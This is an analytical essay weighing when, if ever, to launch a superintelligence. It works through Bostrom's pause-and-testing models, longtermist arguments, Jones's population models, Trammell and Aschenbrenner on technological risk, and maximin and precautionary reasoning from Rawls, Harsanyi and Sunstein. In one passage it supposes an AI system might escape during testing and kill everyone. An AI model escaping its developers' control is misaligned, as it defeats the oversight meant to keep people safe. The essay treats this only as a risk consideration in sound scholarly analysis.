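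The same few figures, 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years, keep appearing because they mark the ends of the stages Bostrom assumed. Pausing while safety work is going quickly and ending the pause when it slows down makes sense under many schedules. But the finding that the pause should last months or a few years comes mostly from the schedule he assumed. Nobody knows how fast such work would go, because there has never been a superintelligence to work on.

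On this schedule, 1.3 years of work during the pause also leaves a little over half of the risk, so a risk that starts at 50 percent is still about 26 percent at launch.

Bostrom next lets the chooser speed up the arrival of the capability as well. Suppose it would normally take five more years, during which safety work removes 5 percent of the risk a year, and a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk. The best plan is to reach the capability immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of the normal date. Hurrying helps because a year of safety work achieves more with the real system than without it. Bostrom calls the general pattern of reaching the capability quickly and then pausing before launch "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 80 percent, however, the best plan is to take the full five years and then pause for another 2.2.

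The slogan's advice depends on the model's assumption that the AI can cause extinction only when somebody launches it. A real system that could kill everyone after deployment might also escape during testing, in which case reaching the capability sooner would bring some of the danger forward too. Bostrom considers that the world may become more dangerous around this time, for example because weaker AI systems help people make biological weapons. If the ordinary death rate doubled once the capability existed, the best pause for a 20 percent risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months. But that calculation raises only the risk of dying from other causes, not the risk from the superintelligence itself.

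The pause may also never happen, because developers who have hurried to reach the capability may not want to stop there. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, push the work towards less careful developers, or become a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to work on safety. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, which is less than the 1.3 years that is often best in his model.

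In a further version, the chooser doesn't know how dangerous the system is and learns from tests. The starting risk is one of seven equally likely values, ranging from 1 to 99 percent. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best launch date now depends on the results, so developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing.

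Tests can make the launch later and safer, or earlier and riskier. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, they move the average launch from 1.5 to 3 years after the capability arrives and lower the average risk from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, they bring the launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because good results make a long precautionary wait unnecessary. Expected utility rises in both, though by less than 4 percent. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

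### How much is the thousandth year worth?

The 97 percent figure is for a curvature of zero. To include curvature, Bostrom makes utility a power of the years lived, years^(1−γ). For a plain choice between 40 years for certain and a gamble on 1,400, the break-even risk becomes

p* = 1 − 35^(−(1−γ)).

With 3 percent discounting, 1.8 takes the place of 35.

| Curvature γ | Break-even, no discounting | Break-even, 3% discounting |
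|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 44% |
| 0.26 | 93% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 6% |

Bostrom uses a γ of 0.26 as his main value and also tries 0.15 and 0.35. He concludes that "even substantial risk aversion does not radically alter the overall picture". He is right within that range, since a γ of 0.35 still gives an undiscounted break-even of 90 percent. But 0.35 is not substantial risk aversion. The acceptable risk falls quickly at higher values, as the table shows, and approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

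These values are not comparable with Jones's, which were mostly between 1 and 3, because his γ describes how quickly extra consumption within a year of life becomes less valuable to people, while Bostrom's describes how quickly extra years do. A person could easily have a high γ for one and a low γ for the other.

The 0.26 comes from health economics. Bostrom reports that studies of how people value different lengths of life typically find exponents between 0.65 and 0.85, which correspond to a γ between 0.15 and 0.35. He cites Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005), who estimated curves for the value of length of life in several states of health, and Abellán-Perpiñán and colleagues (2006), who found that a power function predicted people's choices best. He also tries an exponential function, which gives broadly similar delays.

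This is reasonable evidence about lives of ordinary length, but it is much less certain that it applies to a life of 1,400 years. A curve that fits people's preferences between, say, ten and thirty more years could level off or keep climbing after two hundred, and we can't tell which from those studies.

With γ = 0.26, doubling a person's remaining life makes it 1.67 times as good, so the person should accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death in exchange. Bostrom says that few people would take that gamble on a coin flip, with a 50 percent chance of death, and it seems unlikely that many more would take it at 39 percent. Someone who would go no higher than 10 percent has a γ of about 0.85 on this formula, which puts their undiscounted break-even for 1,400 years at about 42 percent. People may also refuse because they give extra weight to bad outcomes, so their refusal doesn't settle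 the value of γ, but it suggests that 0.26 understates how cautious people are about their own deaths.

Some people hold a more extreme view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup": dying before about seventy is bad, but living much beyond it adds little. On this view, the extra years from a successful launch lose most of their value, though better quality of life would still count. Bostrom suspects that people drawn to this view are thinking of the illness and loneliness of old age, which a successful launch would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that the patients valued their remaining months, but it is weaker evidence about the value of living for many centuries.

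### Objections and replies

Many readers took the 97 percent figure as an endorsement of extreme risk. Bostrom replied that the simple model isn't meant to show that such a risk is "acceptable", only that a launch would raise life expectancy if the risk were below that level. He made the point because he had seen opponents of AI claim or imply the opposite. His reply describes the mathematics accurately, but the paper's wording makes the misreading easy. The table with the 97 percent figure is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", and the abstract describes even high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting".

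One reader based an objection on a footnote in which Bostrom lets p stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, killing 97 percent of people for certain to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years of life scores the same as a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. The reader argued that almost anyone would find the first deal monstrous, and that the second is worse because it probably leaves nobody to carry on. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even when the numbers match, and that the first deal produces very unequal outcomes. Both replies appeal to moral considerations outside the model, so they support the reader's view that life expectancy alone is a poor guide to what is acceptable.

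A related complaint is that people want more than years of life for themselves. They also want their children to do well and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom had discussed concern for relatives in the paper. A grandmother may favour delay for her grandchildren's sake, but they may favour haste for hers, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. This reasoning covers only people who already exist. He agreed that a wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had put off. He also said that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct by itself, but that it could be part of a more complex view.

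Even modest concern for later generations makes a large difference to the best launch date. Another reader asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for those who come after them. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best launch for people now alive comes after eight months and gives them about 1,120 expected years. Giving up a tenth leaves them with 1,008 and allows a wait of 11 years. By then, on Bostrom's formula, the risk of extinction has fallen from about 19 to 6 percent. The best date is therefore much less precise than it looks. People now alive lose relatively little if the launch comes a decade later, and someone who gives future people any real weight could easily accept that loss.

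Much of the case for haste depends on assuming that superintelligence, and nothing else, will end ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the eight-month wait in the same example would become nearly 11 years. If medicine ended ageing first, people could wait safely. Suppose the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the capability existed. The best pause for a 50 percent risk would then rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years in the model with a burst of safety progress, or to about 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5 percent.

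Readers asked why Bostrom had not estimated how likely such a medical advance is. He replied that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, as would better cryonics, which preserves people's bodies at very low temperatures in the hope that later technology can revive them. But medical progress on ageing has been slow, and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. This is a reason to expect little from either soon, but an estimate is still needed, because someone who sees a good chance of major progress against ageing within thirty years should assume that the person without superintelligence will live more than another 40 years.

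The exact figure of 1,400 years matters less. One reader called it arbitrary and claimed that using a million or a billion years instead would make the model favour an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate a point, but said his fuller models would not behave that way. The simple timing model doesn't either, since with safety progress of 10 percent a year, an unlimited lifespan raises the launch threshold only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent.

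The harshest criticism is of Bostrom's decision to consider only existing people. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this restriction a "deniability clause". If anyone objects that the recommendations are reckless, Bostrom can say that they are only the results of a calculation, while readers in power take them as advice. Haggstrom blames him for publishing this analysis now and leaving the impersonal one for a future that may never come. He also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but largely ignores their preferences, and that the paper does not mention consent. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in order to live to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, though the coin flip suggests he is right that people are averse to such gambles.

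In the discussion under his post, Bostrom replied to a commenter who made much the same charge as Haggstrom, though he has not answered Haggstrom directly there. The commenter predicted that people would quote the paper loosely in favour of acceleration. Bostrom called this "plausible" and said it was true of much of his other writing. He defended working out the implications of one moral view at a time as normal practice in philosophy, and noted that his earlier papers had done the same for the impersonal view.

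That is a good defence of the calculations but a weaker one of the prose around them, which often leaves out the condition. In his conclusions, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding that it is appropriate only if we count nobody but the living. In the version of the introduction on his website, he says it is "clear" that people would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the LessWrong version he says this is "plausible".

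## Does counting future generations favour delay?

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) works out what someone who counts future people as well as present ones should want. Bostrom wrote it more than twenty years before he made a case for haste on behalf of people now alive. The paper starts from the resources that go unused while humanity stays on Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

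That sounds like an argument for the greatest possible hurry, but Bostrom concluded the opposite, because even a long delay would use up only a tiny part of the future. Suppose the future would last L years and every year is equally valuable. A delay of d years costs d/L of the total. Lowering the risk of extinction by x adds about x of the total, so it is worth a delay of up to

d = xL.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If L is one billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, which Bostrom gives as a minimum. The formula gives too short a delay when the risk is high, because waiting loses nothing if humanity dies anyway. The exact delay is xL/(1 − p + x), where p is the starting risk and x is the cut in risk. If p is 50 percent, a cut of one percentage point is worth almost 20 million years.

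Nobody proposes a pause of that length. By this argument, a year's delay loses a billionth of the future, so almost any change it makes to humanity's chance of survival, good or bad, matters more.

Suppose the launch risk starts at 20 percent, safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, and other extinction hazards carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year. Under the timing rule from the previous section, someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait 29 years, when the launch risk would be just under 1 percent. The total chance of extinction, including the hazards during the wait, would be about 4 percent. For people now alive, the best time to launch is after eight months, when the launch risk would be about 19 percent. At the death rate in Bostrom's later model, more than half of them would die during a 29-year wait.

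Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a utilitarian who counts future people as well as existing ones should always choose safety over speed, while one who counts only existing people has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age during the delay.

### Caution without risk aversion

Bostrom uses plain expected value, with utility in direct proportion to the number of worthwhile lives, so extinction gets no extra weight beyond the value of the lives lost. Someone following this rule would give up a certain future for a gamble with a 50 percent chance of extinction and a 50 percent chance of a future slightly more than twice as valuable.

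Suppose superintelligence were the only way to settle the Virgo Supercluster, and the alternative were ten billion people living on Earth for just as long. G would be about ten trillion, and the break-even risk would be below 100% by only one part in ten trillion. Counting future people can therefore favour waiting over launching now, while also favouring, by an enormous margin, launching eventually over never launching.

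Waiting would lose even less utility if each additional year of the future added less than the one before. If utility grew with the square root of the future's length, for example, losing 2 percent of the years would reduce utility by only about 1 percent. It would then be worth waiting up to 20 million years to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

Discounting weakens the argument for delay much more. At a discount rate of ρ a year, postponing the whole future by d years reduces its value by a fraction of roughly ρd. Lowering the risk by one percentage point therefore justifies a delay of about 0.01/ρ years, which is ten years at a rate of 0.1 percent and four months at 3 percent. Bostrom says his conclusion can hold under "some degree" of discounting, but a constant rate would have to be tiny for it to do so.

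### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

In 2003 Bostrom summed up the utilitarian's task as "Minimize existential risk!" In 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he restated it as a rule of thumb called maxipok, which says to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe.

Maxipok sounds like maximin, but its advice can be quite different. Maximin ranks options by their worst possible outcome, however improbable, whereas maxipok ranks them only by the probability of avoiding catastrophe. Bostrom joked that since nobody can remove every risk of extinction, maximin would have us all party as if there were no tomorrow. In the example above, launching after either eight months or 29 years could end in extinction, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Maxipok favours the 29-year wait because it raises humanity's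 chance of survival from 81 to 96 percent.

Maxipok can also conflict with expected utility, because it treats all OK outcomes alike. Given a choice between a 90 percent chance of a future worth 100 and a 91 percent chance of a future worth 60, someone following maxipok takes the second, although its expected value is about 55 and the first's is 90. The definition of existential catastrophe limits this problem, since a future in which humanity had lost most of its prospects would not count as OK. For the same reason, maxipok would not support a permanent ban if superintelligence were the only way to realise most of those prospects.

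### Longer lives or more people?

Jones's single-gamble model at first gives a similar result. The planner's effective discount rate, R, is impatience plus the death rate minus the birth rate. With γ = 2, a singularity is worth 7/R, and ordinary growth is worth 1/(R + 0.02) less.

As R approaches zero, 7/R grows without limit but the shortfall never exceeds 50, so it makes no sense to risk an endless future to reach the utility ceiling sooner. The acceptable risk falls from 7.1 percent when R is 2 percent to 3.1 percent when R is 0.55 percent, and approaches zero as R falls further.

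If AI also halves mortality, less discounting has the opposite effect. Jones considers a planner whose R is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, because AI lowers the death rate by half a point. The future after a successful launch is then worth 7/0.0005, or 14,000, compared with about 1,230 without AI. G is a little over 11, so the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 91 percent. The cutoff is also 91 percent for γ = 3.

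This figure comes from the size of the population. With the birth rate fixed, lower mortality permanently raises annual population growth by half a percentage point. After a century the population is 65 percent larger than it would have been, and after a thousand years it is about 150 times larger. A planner with a very low discount rate counts nearly all of those people. This result doesn't require a growing population. If the planner has no impatience at all, Jones's numbers imply a population that shrinks by 0.55 percent a year without AI and by 0.05 percent with it.

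To address the worry about population growth, Jones gives a second example in which a fixed number of people are born each year, everyone lives for a fixed number of years, and the planner doesn't discount. Doubling life expectancy doubles the population once, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. Jones concludes that his result doesn't depend on permanently faster population growth. However, the 91 percent figure does depend on it, and even the 50 percent figure depends on having twice as many people alive. If births fell enough to keep the population constant, the total number of life-years lived each year would be the same whether people lived to 100 or to 200, so a planner who only adds up life-years would see no benefit in longer lives.

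Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden challenge the special status of extinction in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?: Not in Standard Population Models*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*. In such models, other events can also have the permanent effects that make extinction seem uniquely bad. If births are proportional to population, saving 1 percent of the people alive today makes every later generation 1 percent larger. For a planner who adds up everyone's welfare, this is worth about as much as removing a 1 percent risk of extinction.

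Under Jones's low-discount assumptions, even a temporary benefit from AI could justify a large risk of extinction. Suppose medicine would halve mortality in a century without AI, so launching AI now would only bring that gain forward by a hundred years. The planner would still accept about a 39 percent risk of extinction, because the earlier fall in mortality would make the population permanently 65 percent larger.

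It seems unlikely that births would stay proportional to population for thousands of years. If limited resources or people's choices about family size eventually returned the population to a fixed level, the benefit of saving lives today would fade, and extinction would again be exceptional. Jones also admits that his planner gives equal weight to the death of 10 percent of the population and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. He notes that many people feel the two should count differently, which could justify lower cutoffs.

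### When speed lowers the total risk

Everyone who wants humanity to last might still favour speed if waiting is dangerous enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress would probably lower the cumulative risk of existential catastrophe, or leave it unchanged, provided that governments regulate well. In their basic model, the yearly hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, A. The cumulative hazard is

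X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the speed of progress. The faster humanity moves through each level, the less time it spends exposed to the dangers there.

Suppose humanity has to get through a dangerous stretch of technology that takes 50 years at today's pace, with a hazard of 0.2 percent a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.1, which gives a 9.5 percent chance of extinction. Doubling the pace halves the cumulative hazard and lowers the chance to 4.9 percent. But if the danger comes from ten risky experiments along the way, each adding 0.01, the total is 0.1 at any pace. Hurrying could also make each experiment more dangerous, for example by leaving researchers less time to learn from the previous one.

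| Source of danger | Extinction risk over 50 years | At double speed |
|---|---|---|
| State risk of 0.2% a year | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Transition risk, each step equally dangerous at any pace | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Transition risk, each step twice as dangerous at double speed | 9.5% | 18.1% |

The safest pace depends on how these dangers combine. Suppose the state risk in the table is joined by a quarter as much transition risk of the type that rises with speed. Doubling the pace would lower the total risk from 11.8 to 9.5 percent, but doubling it again would raise it back to 11.8 percent. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of progress is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on that version, stopping for good can lower transition risk because humanity never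 runs the most advanced experiments, though the state risk would remain.

The danger of launching a superintelligence is mostly a transition risk, so this argument gives only limited support for launching one sooner. Moving faster reduces exposure only to state risk. *AI acceleration*, a Faster, please! newsletter post in favour of faster progress, misses this distinction when it says that if safe AI takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of twenty means less exposure to danger.

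Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that all technology speeds up together. Speeding up AI alone could bring a dangerous system forward without bringing forward the defences against it.

Another problem arises if safety depends on how much time has passed. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, policy improves steadily over time regardless of technological progress, and the hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, which leaves a 14 percent chance of surviving for ever. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and extinction is certain. Treaties and long-running safety tests may well depend on time in this way, since faster computers do little to speed them up.

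Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect policy to improve faster when technology improves faster. As people get richer, they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. Existential risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, and faster growth would make the safer period arrive sooner. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some see it in the pollution of industrialising countries.

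Governments could also speed up protective technology in particular. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even a few years' head start for such technology could be valuable if transformative AI is near. This would provide some of the safety benefits of growth without speeding up the dangerous steps.

### How long is the future?

Bostrom's figure of ten million years depends on humanity lasting a very long time if it survives the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this in *High Risk, Low Reward*. He argues that people who believe extinction is likely have less reason to think preventing it is astronomically valuable, because if humanity survives this century, it still has to survive the next one.

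Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent in this and every later century, and each century that humanity survives is worth 1. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on, which adds up to 4. Removing all of this century's risk raises the total to 5, a gain of one century. Cutting the risk by one percentage point gains a twentieth of that, which is five years instead of ten million.

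The huge figure holds only if the risk is high now and very low later. Philosophers call the high-risk period a "time of perils". If the risk fell to one in a million per century after this one, a cut of one percentage point today would be worth about a million years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that people have defended the claim that we live in such a period "surprisingly little, for its importance", and they offer the Kuznets curve to support it.

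According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad thought an earlier version of that argument, by Aschenbrenner alone, was the best case for a time of perils. But he objected that it treated consumption as the source of the danger. The most worrying risks plausibly come from technology, in which case the model gives no strong reason to expect them to fall. Aschenbrenner's newer work with Trammell answers part of this objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology, but its conclusion still depends on society spending sensibly on safety. A successful superintelligence might end the time of perils by itself, since Bostrom expects it to help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons, but nobody can be sure that it would.

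Persistent risk has only a small effect on the best launch date. A risk of 20 percent a century is about 0.22 percent a year. In the earlier example, where the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, someone who counts all generations would wait about 22 years instead of 29, assuming that life after the launch is far better than life before it. The length of the future hardly affects this date, because a successful launch leads to the same expected future whether it comes early or late. It has a much larger effect on how much people now alive should give up for the wait. Compared with the future lives at stake, their interests are negligible if the future lasts a billion years, but not if it lasts four centuries.

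## When does maximin forbid building, and when does it fall silent?

Every calculation so far has used a probability of extinction, which nobody knows. Maximin doesn't need one because it compares only the worst outcomes. That makes it attractive to people who distrust all the forecasts, but what it implies about building superintelligence depends on whether humanity could go extinct even if nobody builds it.

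Abraham Wald brought maximin into statistics in works published between 1939 and 1950. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) summarises the standard framework. A chooser lists the "states of nature", meaning the ways the world might be, and works out how good each action would be in each state. The chooser can then discard any action that is sometimes worse than another and never better. This doesn't settle the running example, because launching is better if the AI would be safe and not launching is better if it would be deadly. Maximin is one way to choose among the actions that remain, but Dominitz and Manski stress that there is no single best way.

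In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi recalls that maximin and its variants were the prevailing rules for decisions under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s. Theorists then noticed how often these rules led to unacceptable decisions, and most of them moved to expected utility, using personal degrees of belief where they had no measured probabilities. Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who had revived maximin in 1971.

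### Rawls's conditions

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. He thinks they would choose as if an enemy would assign it. The worst outcome in his problem is the life of the worst-off person, whereas in the running example it is the worst state of the whole world.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, the revised edition, illustrates the rule with these gains and losses, in hundreds of dollars:

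| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin picks the third decision, which guarantees at least $500. But if the three circumstances are equally likely, the third decision also has the highest average, $633 compared with $433 for each of the others. Maximising the average would lead to the same choice, so the table doesn't show why anyone should prefer maximin.

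Rawls also discusses a case where the two rules lead to different choices. One option pays 0 or n, and the other pays 1/n or 1. If n is 100, a follower of maximin gives up a chance of 100 to be sure of at least 0.01. Rawls accepts that this becomes irrational once n is large enough, and writes that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty".

Rawls thinks maximin is plausible only in situations with three features, which he takes from the economist William Fellner. The chooser can't know the probabilities, or has only very insecure estimates of them. The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. And the other options could have outcomes the chooser could hardly accept.

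According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls later decided that the condition about probabilities plays only a minor role. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) supports a similar view. It distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes. People may dislike unknown odds, or they may think worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the odds are known. It argues that the second is the better basis for both Rawls's treatment of the worst-off and the precautionary principle.

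### Does AI meet them?

The precautionary principle has many versions. A mild one, in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against them. Stronger versions require precautions whenever we can't rule out serious harm. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, part of the motive is that people have often ignored early warnings and suffered avoidable damage.

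The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to make the idea more exact in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) by requiring precautions only where Rawls's three conditions hold. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes Gardiner's example, in which option A pays $100 or gets you shot, and option B pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B seems the sensible choice. Sunstein points out that A might be better if you knew the chance of being shot was one in ten million. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies to Gardiner that a handful of different practices in navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than his single principle does.

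Gardiner applied his principle to climate change and genetically modified crops. Superintelligence meets the condition about probabilities fairly well. Sunstein doesn't think anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. But the odds may become clearer with testing and experience, which he notes can be a reason to put off a decision. With AI, that could mean delaying either a launch or a law against one.

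The condition about gains is much harder to meet. It holds for someone who cares only about wealth and gets little benefit from more of it, like Jones's planner with γ = 2. It may also hold for people with Bostrom's "full cup" view, who see little value in living far beyond seventy. But most people would care a great deal about a cure for cancer or another century of good health. Sunstein reports that the philosopher Jon Elster, writing about nuclear power, recommended maximin where the alternatives have the same best outcome, but launching and never launching have different best outcomes.

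Rawls also assumes that the chooser can be sure of the minimum, but nobody alive has that assurance. For someone with one year to live, launching offers either 1,400 years of life or immediate death, while never launching offers one year. A follower of maximin would still refuse to launch. Rawls could dismiss his own example with a large n because he thought such extreme choices couldn't arise in designing a society, but a dying person who hopes for a cure faces a very similar choice.

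Counting future generations changes which choice fits the condition. If the future is very long, a few years' delay loses almost none of it, so launching now gains little over launching later. But a later launch might also cause extinction, so both options have the same worst outcome. Maximin therefore can't choose between them, even though the choice fits the condition almost perfectly.

Extinction is certainly an outcome people could hardly accept. This counts in favour of "never" only if that option avoids it.

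### From a veto to silence

The table below lists four states of the world, on the assumption that a safe superintelligence would prevent any other catastrophe that would kill everyone.

| State of the world | Launch | Never launch |
|---|---|---|
| AI would be safe, no other catastrophe | G | 1 |
| AI would be deadly, no other catastrophe | 0 | 1 |
| AI would be safe, another catastrophe coming | G | 0 |
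| AI would be deadly, another catastrophe coming | 0 | 0 |

If no other catastrophe is possible, only the top two states matter. "Never" then guarantees 1, so maximin forbids the launch however large G is.

Now suppose there is also a one-in-a-billion chance of another catastrophe. The worst outcome of both options is then 0, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either, even if the launch has a 99 percent chance of killing everyone.

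The real world is of this second kind, because humanity already faces other state risks. Anyone who wants to use maximin to argue against building AI therefore has to modify the rule.

### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to ignore outcomes with a probability below some threshold, say 1 percent. If a launch carries a 5 percent risk of extinction and all other hazards carry 0.5 percent, the rule forbids the launch. If the other hazards rise to 2 percent, it again can't rank the two options. If safety work instead cuts the launch risk to 0.9 percent, the rule ignores extinction under both options and recommends a launch for any G above 1. These sudden changes would matter less if the 1 percent threshold weren't arbitrary. The result also depends on the period considered, since a hazard of 0.1 percent a year is below the threshold for a single year but adds up to about 5 percent over fifty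 years.

A more reasonable threshold would depend on the size of the disaster. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) complains that public discussion of AI often overlooks the basic safety rule that a more disastrous failure has to be more improbable before we can ignore it. Suppose someone ignores a one-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, an expected toll of 0.1 deaths. If the threshold falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the same person can ignore a chance of killing all eight billion people only if it is below about one in 80 billion. That threshold is far too low to exclude other causes of extinction, so maximin would still give no answer. Price's principle is sound, but it works better in expected utility, where a risk counts in proportion to both its size and its probability.

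Another repair breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes. Rawls applies a version of this to people. Harsanyi explains that if the worst-off people in two societies are equally badly off, Rawls compares the second-worst-off, and so on. In the table, each option gives 0 in two of the four states. The next-worst result is G for a launch and 1 for "never", so launching now ranks higher, even if the AI would almost certainly be deadly.

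That verdict depends on how finely the chooser divides up the possibilities. Suppose a deadly AI might kill people with either a disease or weapons, and the chooser counts these as separate states. Launching now gives 0 in four of the six states, while "never" gives 0 in three, so the rule forbids the launch. If the chooser instead splits the other catastrophe into an asteroid and a war, the counts reverse and the rule recommends launching. Neither split changes anything about the world. Probabilities would prevent this, because splitting a state also splits its probability, but the rule doesn't use them.

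Gardiner's safeguard is to count only "realistic" threats. Sunstein observes in a footnote that dismissing a threat as unrealistic already means assigning it a rough probability. The safeguard can survive this objection, because a person can know that a danger is trivial without knowing the odds of serious ones. But the test would have to count extinction from AI as realistic and exclude extinction from every other cause. Someone who finds a rogue superintelligence realistic will have trouble dismissing a pandemic that a malicious group designed to kill everyone.

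Sunstein also cites experiments on sharing out goods, in which most people chose to raise average well-being as long as nobody fell below a floor. The equivalent here would be to cap extinction risk, perhaps at Aaronson's 0.02, and maximise expected utility below the cap. This rule is more sensible than maximin, but it needs the probabilities that maximin was supposed to do without. The cap also has to apply to the risk added by a launch, because if other hazards carried a 5 percent risk of extinction, even never launching would break a 2 percent cap on total risk.

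### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

Harsanyi's best-known objection to maximin concerns a person in New York with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight, which might crash. A follower of maximin has to take the New York job, however unlikely the crash and however much better the Chicago job. Harsanyi argues that, on the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

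He traces the problem to maximin's lack of continuity. A reasonable person's reluctance to fly should shrink as the chance of a crash approaches zero, but maximin treats every chance above zero alike, whether it is one in two or one in a billion.

Harsanyi assumes that the person has no chance of dying soon from anything else, and on that assumption maximin wrongly forbids the flight. Without it, someone who stays in New York might also be hit by a car, so death is the worst outcome either way and maximin can't rank the two choices. Dropping the assumption therefore does little to defend the rule, since it still doesn't help the person decide about the job. The launch example has the same problem.

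The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Rawls's behalf that showing maximin is usually irrational doesn't show that it always is. Rawls applied it to a choice that people make once, can't reverse and must live with for ever. Where people can recover from their losses, they have much less reason to be so careful. Extinction is also irreversible, but so is a passenger's death in a plane crash, and people still fly. Irreversibility is a good reason to place a very large value on what we might lose, but it doesn't show that the probability of losing it is irrelevant.

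Harsanyi also claims that maximin leads to reasonable choices only where expected utility leads to nearly the same ones. Rawls's table of gains and losses fits this claim. So does the example of a high-risk launch with a small benefit, which people can reject under either rule.

### Sunstein's qualified defence

In the abstract of *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he finds it attractive in a few circumstances. In one, the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also support eliminating them.

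Sunstein's 2024 essay defends maximin more fully for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. Economists have long objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow the rule. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes known odds. Refusing a one-in-a-million risk for a huge prize is absurdly cautious, but refusing an unknown risk may not be. He concedes that a version of the objection still works if we know the risk lies in a low range, such as 0.02 to 0.05 percent. His answer therefore won't satisfy someone who is sure the danger from AI is tiny.

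Another objection is that the argument for maximin is trivial. If people can remove a possible catastrophe for a dollar, they obviously should. Real precautions usually cost much more, and Sunstein advises asking, even without probabilities, how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much we lose by avoiding it.

Suppose one option could yield 10 or −5 and another could yield 15 or −6. Maximin favours the first because −5 is better than −6. If the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial and the extra five points in the best case are valuable, Sunstein would not insist on the first option. If that difference is a matter of life and death, maximin becomes much more attractive.

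His remarks about AI follow the same pattern. He warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. But he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He says AI may be such a case, and he accepts that we might end up taking too many precautions.

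These statements are compatible if the precautions sacrifice much less than giving up the technology would. Compulsory testing or a short pause could pass Sunstein's test, because most of the benefits would still arrive. A permanent ban is much less likely to pass. It would remove the worst case of a launch, but the loss could be enormous for anyone who expects a large G.

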